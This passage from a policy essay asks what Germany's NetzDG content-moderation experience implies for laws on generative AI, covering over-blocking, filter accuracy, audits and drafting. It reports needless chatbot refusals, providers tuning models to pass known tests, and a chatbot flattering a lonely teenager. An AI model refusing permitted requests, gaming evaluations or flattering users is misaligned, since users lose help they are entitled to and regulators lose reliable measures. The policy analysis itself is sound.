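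Groups that campaign against extremism and hate also wanted penalties, but thought the law too weak. For the Counter Extremism Project's *NetzDG 2.0* (2020), researchers reported videos and photos that they considered manifestly illegal. YouTube blocked only 35% of the videos, and sometimes blocked one copy of a video but not another. Facebook blocked the reported photos but left up unreported illegal ones in the same folder. The group concluded that complaints were not enough. Platforms already used upload filters against pirated films and nudity, so in its view the only open question was how to use them against terrorist content.

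For AI, this reading implies that a credible penalty can make companies prevent harm even if regulators seldom impose it, and that filters would prevent more harm than complaints do. Neither the economists nor the Counter Extremism Project draws that conclusion about generative models. The economists' results also support it poorly, because the economists suspect that the law made it harder for attackers to find accomplices online, and an AI filter that refuses one person's request does nothing to break up a group.

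A third reading is that the law had little direct effect. Liesching and colleagues stress that companies removed most posts through their own detection and under their own rules, and that no company was fined for handling complaints badly. The civil society organisations Griffin interviewed thought the law had hardly changed the amount or visibility of hate speech.

Liesching and colleagues nevertheless see more signs of over-blocking than against it. Both conclusions can be true if the law rarely decided a case but made companies apply their own rules more cautiously. A similar AI law might then change little at providers that already use filters, and any change would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the providers' own policies. The study by Liesching and colleagues was published in 2021, before ChatGPT, and does not discuss such a law.

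The three readings are largely compatible, because hate can fall while lawful posts disappear and regulators impose hardly any fines. The dispute is about the size of each effect, and nobody has measured the removal of lawful posts well enough to weigh it against the estimated benefits.

### Where generative models differ from social networks

In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compares generative AI and social media on 21 features and finds that they share 12, including content moderation and opaque software. She regards most of the differences as matters of degree. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes a basic dilemma common to both, which is that limits on harmful content can also make a service much less useful. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that ignoring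 the lessons of social media would mean repeating its mistakes with graver consequences.

However many features automated moderation and generative models share, a single difference may remove the condition on which a particular finding depended. An important difference is that the provider's own system writes the answer. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries themselves and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

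In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng proposes a rule closer to the one for social networks. A provider would be liable for neglecting a duty of care, which would depend heavily on whether it knew of the specific infringement. A provider could often wait for a complaint under this proposal, as networks could under the NetzDG, whereas the Google ruling gives it reason to block a doubtful statement before anyone has read it.

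Chatbots would draw fewer complaints than social networks. Anyone in Germany could report a public Facebook post, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and a user who wanted dangerous instructions won't report receiving them. The most likely complainants are people defamed by an answer and parents who find a disturbing conversation on their child's phone.

A user whose request the model refuses also has less protection than the author of a deleted post. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) argue in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* that a standalone chatbot does not fit the DSA's categories, which cover services that transmit or store other people's content. If so, the DSA's rights to an explanation and an appeal would not apply. The provider also has no post to restore and can only answer the request later, when the user may no longer need the answer.

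### One-sided penalties favour blocking

This finding depended on two conditions. A network could lose more by leaving up a criminal post than by deleting a lawful one, and its staff were often unsure whether a post was criminal. Both conditions also hold for generative models under most of the new laws, so the threshold for refusing a request falls just as it did for deleting a post.

Penalising only systemic faults, as the EU ban on sexual images does, may not prevent this. Liesching and colleagues doubt that such a limit helped in Germany. The official guidelines on fines did not say whether two, five or 20 missed posts within a short time would point to systemic failure, and a network could avoid fines either way by deleting every doubtful post. The EU ban similarly covers "reproducible" outputs without stating how often an output must recur.

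In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh predict that liability will lead chatbots to give a crisis line number at any sign of distress, or end the conversation, because a provider could face a claim over anything its chatbot said before a suicide. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes how California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter chatbot bill that he feared would lead companies to shut minors out altogether.

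Both are predictions, and commercial pressure works against them because chatbot providers sell answers, whereas a social network loses almost nothing when it removes one comment. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each and found that outright refusals had become rare. The American and French companies in the test faced few legal penalties for political answers, so the result shows how providers behave when the legal risk is low. Alibaba's model systematically refused, and China does restrict such answers. But DeepSeek's model is also Chinese and was less restrictive, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

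Some refusals may also be desirable. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the Guardian version of their essay, Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable. They think a company that won't stand by its system's statements doesn't deserve customers. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for social networks, because refusing to answer withholds a company's product, whereas deleting a post silences a person. But a refusal still harms users who would have received a correct answer and can't afford a human lawyer.

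The incentive therefore carries over, but the German record gives no figure for how many false refusals it would cause.

### Companies comply through broader rules of their own

When social networks in Germany removed reported posts, they usually did so under their own rules, which could be broader than the law and apply worldwide. AI providers can write such rules too, but a refusal trained into a model is harder to confine to one country than a platform rule. YouTube could block a video in Germany alone, and an AI provider can limit an output filter in the same way. To vary a trained refusal by country, the provider needs different instructions or a different model.

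The effect also reaches other companies' products. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, studied how models respond to requests for political criticism. According to its study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a model that refuses such requests may suppress expression in every product that uses it, and users may not notice. PBS News' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that major systems, including American ones, were more likely to refuse criticism of restrictive governments. This is evidence that the restrictions a government wants can appear in models built abroad. It does not show that the threat of penalties caused the refusals, since a model may also have learned them from censored text.

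HateAid (2020) objected to platform rules, as free-expression groups did, but for the opposite reason. It saw the rules as a parallel legal system that let networks escape the NetzDG, and it asked parliament to prevent this. An AI provider's usage policy can similarly obscure the law's role.

Vague duties make this more likely. Keller, in *Regulating platform risk and design*, argues that laws about "risk mitigation" or "design" are all too often disguised mandates against lawful speech. A provider that must reduce an undefined risk has to decide for itself what to prohibit, and a broad prohibition is safer for the provider. Of the five German findings, this one probably carries over most fully.

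### Regulators punish what is easy to prove

The German office fined Facebook for an incomplete report, which it could prove from documents. It never fined a network for misjudging posts, and systemic failure in those judgments was much harder to prove.

A generative model is easier to test because a regulator can send it the same request 1,000 times without searching for posts or waiting for moderators. If 30 answers contain prohibited instructions, the failure rate for that request is about 3%. The regulator can also send harmless requests and measure how often the model wrongly refuses them, an error that Germany's official monitor never looked for. This largely removes the German difficulty for clearly defined outputs, although a provider may train its model to do well on a test it knows in advance.

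Other laws would shift enforcement towards a different kind of easy case. Where a single answer can bring a penalty, as in New York, a screenshot of one shocking conversation may be enough to start proceedings, even though it is little evidence of how often the model fails. A screenshot of a needless refusal would not start a case, because the law does not penalise refusals. Where a law mainly requires a protocol or a report, as California's first chatbot law does, a missing document will remain the simplest fault to prove, as it was in Germany.

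### Classifiers rank better than they decide

Hate speech classifiers proved more useful for choosing what moderators read first than for deleting posts. That advantage depended on prohibited posts being rare and on moderators having time to read the flagged ones. Harmful requests to chatbots are rare too, but as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out, no human moderators take part when a model generates an answer.

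Delay is a bigger obstacle to human review than staffing. A provider that receives ten million requests a day and uses the filter from the earlier example, which flags about 5,100 of every million, would have 51,000 flagged requests to review each day. At 20 requests an hour per reviewer, about 320 people working eight-hour days could read them all. A large provider could afford that, but users will not wait hours for an answer.

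Human review is still useful after the model has answered. A reviewer can suspend an account that repeatedly asks for help with fraud, or find out that a filter keeps blocking nurses. Unlike a classifier on a social network, a model can also ask what the user is trying to do, or answer the harmless part of a question. Users can lie about their purpose, so asking works better where a mistake would do little damage.

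Where missing a harmful request could be catastrophic, even a very imprecise filter may be justified. Suppose each harmful biology request that gets through has a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to €10 billion of damage. Its expected cost is €100,000. If each false refusal costs a researcher €20, blocking is worthwhile even if it stops up to 5,000 acceptable requests for every harmful one. For insults, if a missed request does €5 of harm and a false refusal still costs €20, at least 80% of the filter's blocks would have to be correct.

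These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability for biology. This is dangerous because a terrible enough outcome can seem to justify any filter. The German studies don't help, because economists could count thousands of attacks on refugees before and after the NetzDG, while attacks with biological weapons are far too rare for such a comparison.

### Some users move to services outside the law

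The German evidence shows that extremists used large and small platforms together, but not that the NetzDG caused this. Many kept their accounts on the large networks because they needed an audience there. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon doesn't need an audience, and so gives up less by leaving a regulated chatbot.

Open-weight models make leaving easier still. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the provider's output filter or retrain it to refuse less. A law can regulate companies that offer such a model as an online service, but it is hard to enforce against a copy on someone's own computer. As long as the most capable models run only on their providers' machines, people who leave filtered services have to accept weaker help. This is the main protection that filters on the most capable models offer against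 determined misuse.

People with lawful requests may also leave. Miers and Yeh say that social networks responded to regulatory pressure by restricting discussions of suicide, which pushed people into places with less oversight. They give no figures for this, but they say that over a million people a week use general chatbots for emotional support, so even a small shift could affect many people.

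One German result that might offset such losses does not carry over. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the moderated networks gained users, perhaps because people prefer a service with less hate. A chatbot user never sees what other people ask, so stricter refusals do not make the service more pleasant in the same way. Parents may still prefer a stricter chatbot for a child.

### Contextual speech and narrow categories

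How far the German findings apply also depends on what a law is meant to block. The NetzDG covered offences as different as insult and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, but the disputes over it mostly concerned offences that depend on context.

| Output | What a filter must establish | When it may be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse image | Whether it matches a stored image | Authorised investigations |
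| New child abuse image | Whether it shows the abuse of a child | Authorised safety tests |
| Symbol of a banned organisation | Which symbol it is | Education, art, news |
| Instructions for a biological weapon | Whether the details give practical help | Some medical and defence research |
| Incitement to hatred | What the words mean and what they are for | Quotation, satire, criticism |
| Defamation | Whether a factual claim is false | True statements, opinions |

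Nobody has to weigh political opinions to recognise an abuse image, and hardly any user has a good reason to request one. The practical problem is that a generative model's images are new, so the filter can't match them against a database of known ones and has to classify them instead. But the definition it applies is much clearer than the one for hate.

Weapons instructions are less clear-cut. The harm comes from the information itself, whatever the user's tone, but the same facts may help to develop a vaccine. A law can narrow the category by naming particular pathogens or production steps, but it cannot eliminate the overlap with legitimate research, and a public list of forbidden steps could help an attacker.

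Incitement is harder to identify in a request to a chatbot than in a post on a social network. The network can at least see the words, the account and the replies. When a user asks a model to write a hateful speech, nobody has published anything yet, and the user may be a propagandist, a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson on the 1930s. A filter would have to predict what the user will do with the text, and if the user does post it, the network can still remove it. Compulsory refusals are therefore much easier to justify for abuse images and detailed weapons instructions than for insult or incitement.

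### Drafting choices

A law could hold providers accountable for both missed harmful requests and needless refusals. The simplest version would require them to report how often they make each error, with fines for false or missing reports. A stronger version would charge providers for needless refusals. If a missed harmful answer costs the company €9 and a needless refusal costs €1, refusing is cheaper whenever the answer has more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Adding a €2 charge for each needless refusal would raise that threshold to 25%.

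The charge would need a definition of a needless refusal, and paying people to apply that definition would be expensive. More seriously, the charge would amount to a duty to speak. American companies would probably challenge it under the First Amendment, and a company that feared it might answer a dangerous question. Reports on refusals avoid this problem but put less pressure on providers. They also need a common definition of a refusal that includes evasive answers and switches to a weaker model. Without one, providers will choose the most flattering definition, as Facebook did when it counted complaints.

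Audits should use real requests as well as collections of difficult prompts. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 blocked requests at random from the earlier example, in which fewer than 2% of blocks were correct. They would find about 19 harmful requests and could estimate that between roughly 1% and 3% of all blocks were correct. Harmful requests that the filter missed are much harder to find. It let through five among nearly a million requests, so even a random sample of 100,000 unblocked requests would probably contain none. Auditors also need simulated attacks to test for this error.

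Auditing chatbot conversations raises privacy concerns, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and crimes. Letting strangers read these conversations could deter users more than any filter. Auditors could work only with conversations that users have agreed to share, but those users may ask different questions from everyone else. Appel mentions data donation as one way to support research, along with legal protection for outside researchers. For the NetzDG, the Counter Extremism Project recommended full inspection by the authority and less detailed disclosure to the public. The same arrangement would suit AI filters whose exact rules could help attackers, though the authority would need technical staff and strict limits on passing conversations to the police.

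Lawmakers can also keep the prohibited categories narrow. Müller and Schwarz recommend basing moderation rules on existing law and keeping them clear and narrow, partly so that the cost of compliance does not protect large companies from smaller competitors. For AI, this would favour a ban on abuse images over a duty to prevent "harm to society". However, a narrow law will not cover dangers nobody has listed, so parliament will have to amend it when new ones appear.

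Griffin objects more fundamentally that rules for deleting narrow categories of content fail to address how a platform's design encourages hate, and she wants regulators to examine the whole system. Similarly, a chatbot may flatter a lonely teenager for months without writing a prohibited sentence. Lawmakers should therefore limit compulsory blocking to narrow categories, but they should not limit all regulation that way. Rules on a chatbot's memory or age-appropriate design can address the teenager's case without requiring the model to refuse a subject.

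An appeal is less useful after a refusal than after a deletion, because users need their answer now and can often get one by rewording the question. Few people will fill in a form over one refused question. In Keller's account of copyright law, improper removals remained common even with appeals and penalties. Appeals would be more useful if a successful one changed how later requests are handled. For example, a toxicologist who proves her profession could get access to answers that the filter normally blocks, and the provider could correct the filter for similar requests.

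Checking credentials costs money and creates records of who asks about dangerous subjects. It also favours people backed by an employer or university over hobbyists and freelance journalists. Attackers may steal or buy a verified account, and for the most serious categories that risk may be reason enough to allow no exceptions online.

A law should require providers to record refusals and harmful answers before its main duties take effect. Germany had no such baseline for Facebook's automatic detection or for the removal of lawful posts. A provider could run a fixed set of requests on each new model and keep a protected sample of real requests, including those it refused.

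Measuring a baseline need not delay a law, because legislators usually leave time between adoption and enforcement. California's Adam's Law has more than nine months between the governor's signature and the start of most duties, while New York's chatbot law has only two. But a baseline can be misleading, because providers replace their models so often that refusals may rise or fall for technical reasons, and a company that knows when measurement starts can adjust its filters beforehand. A comparison with users in places without the law would help account for the technical changes, provided the company does not apply the same filter to everyone, which the NetzDG showed companies often prefer to do.
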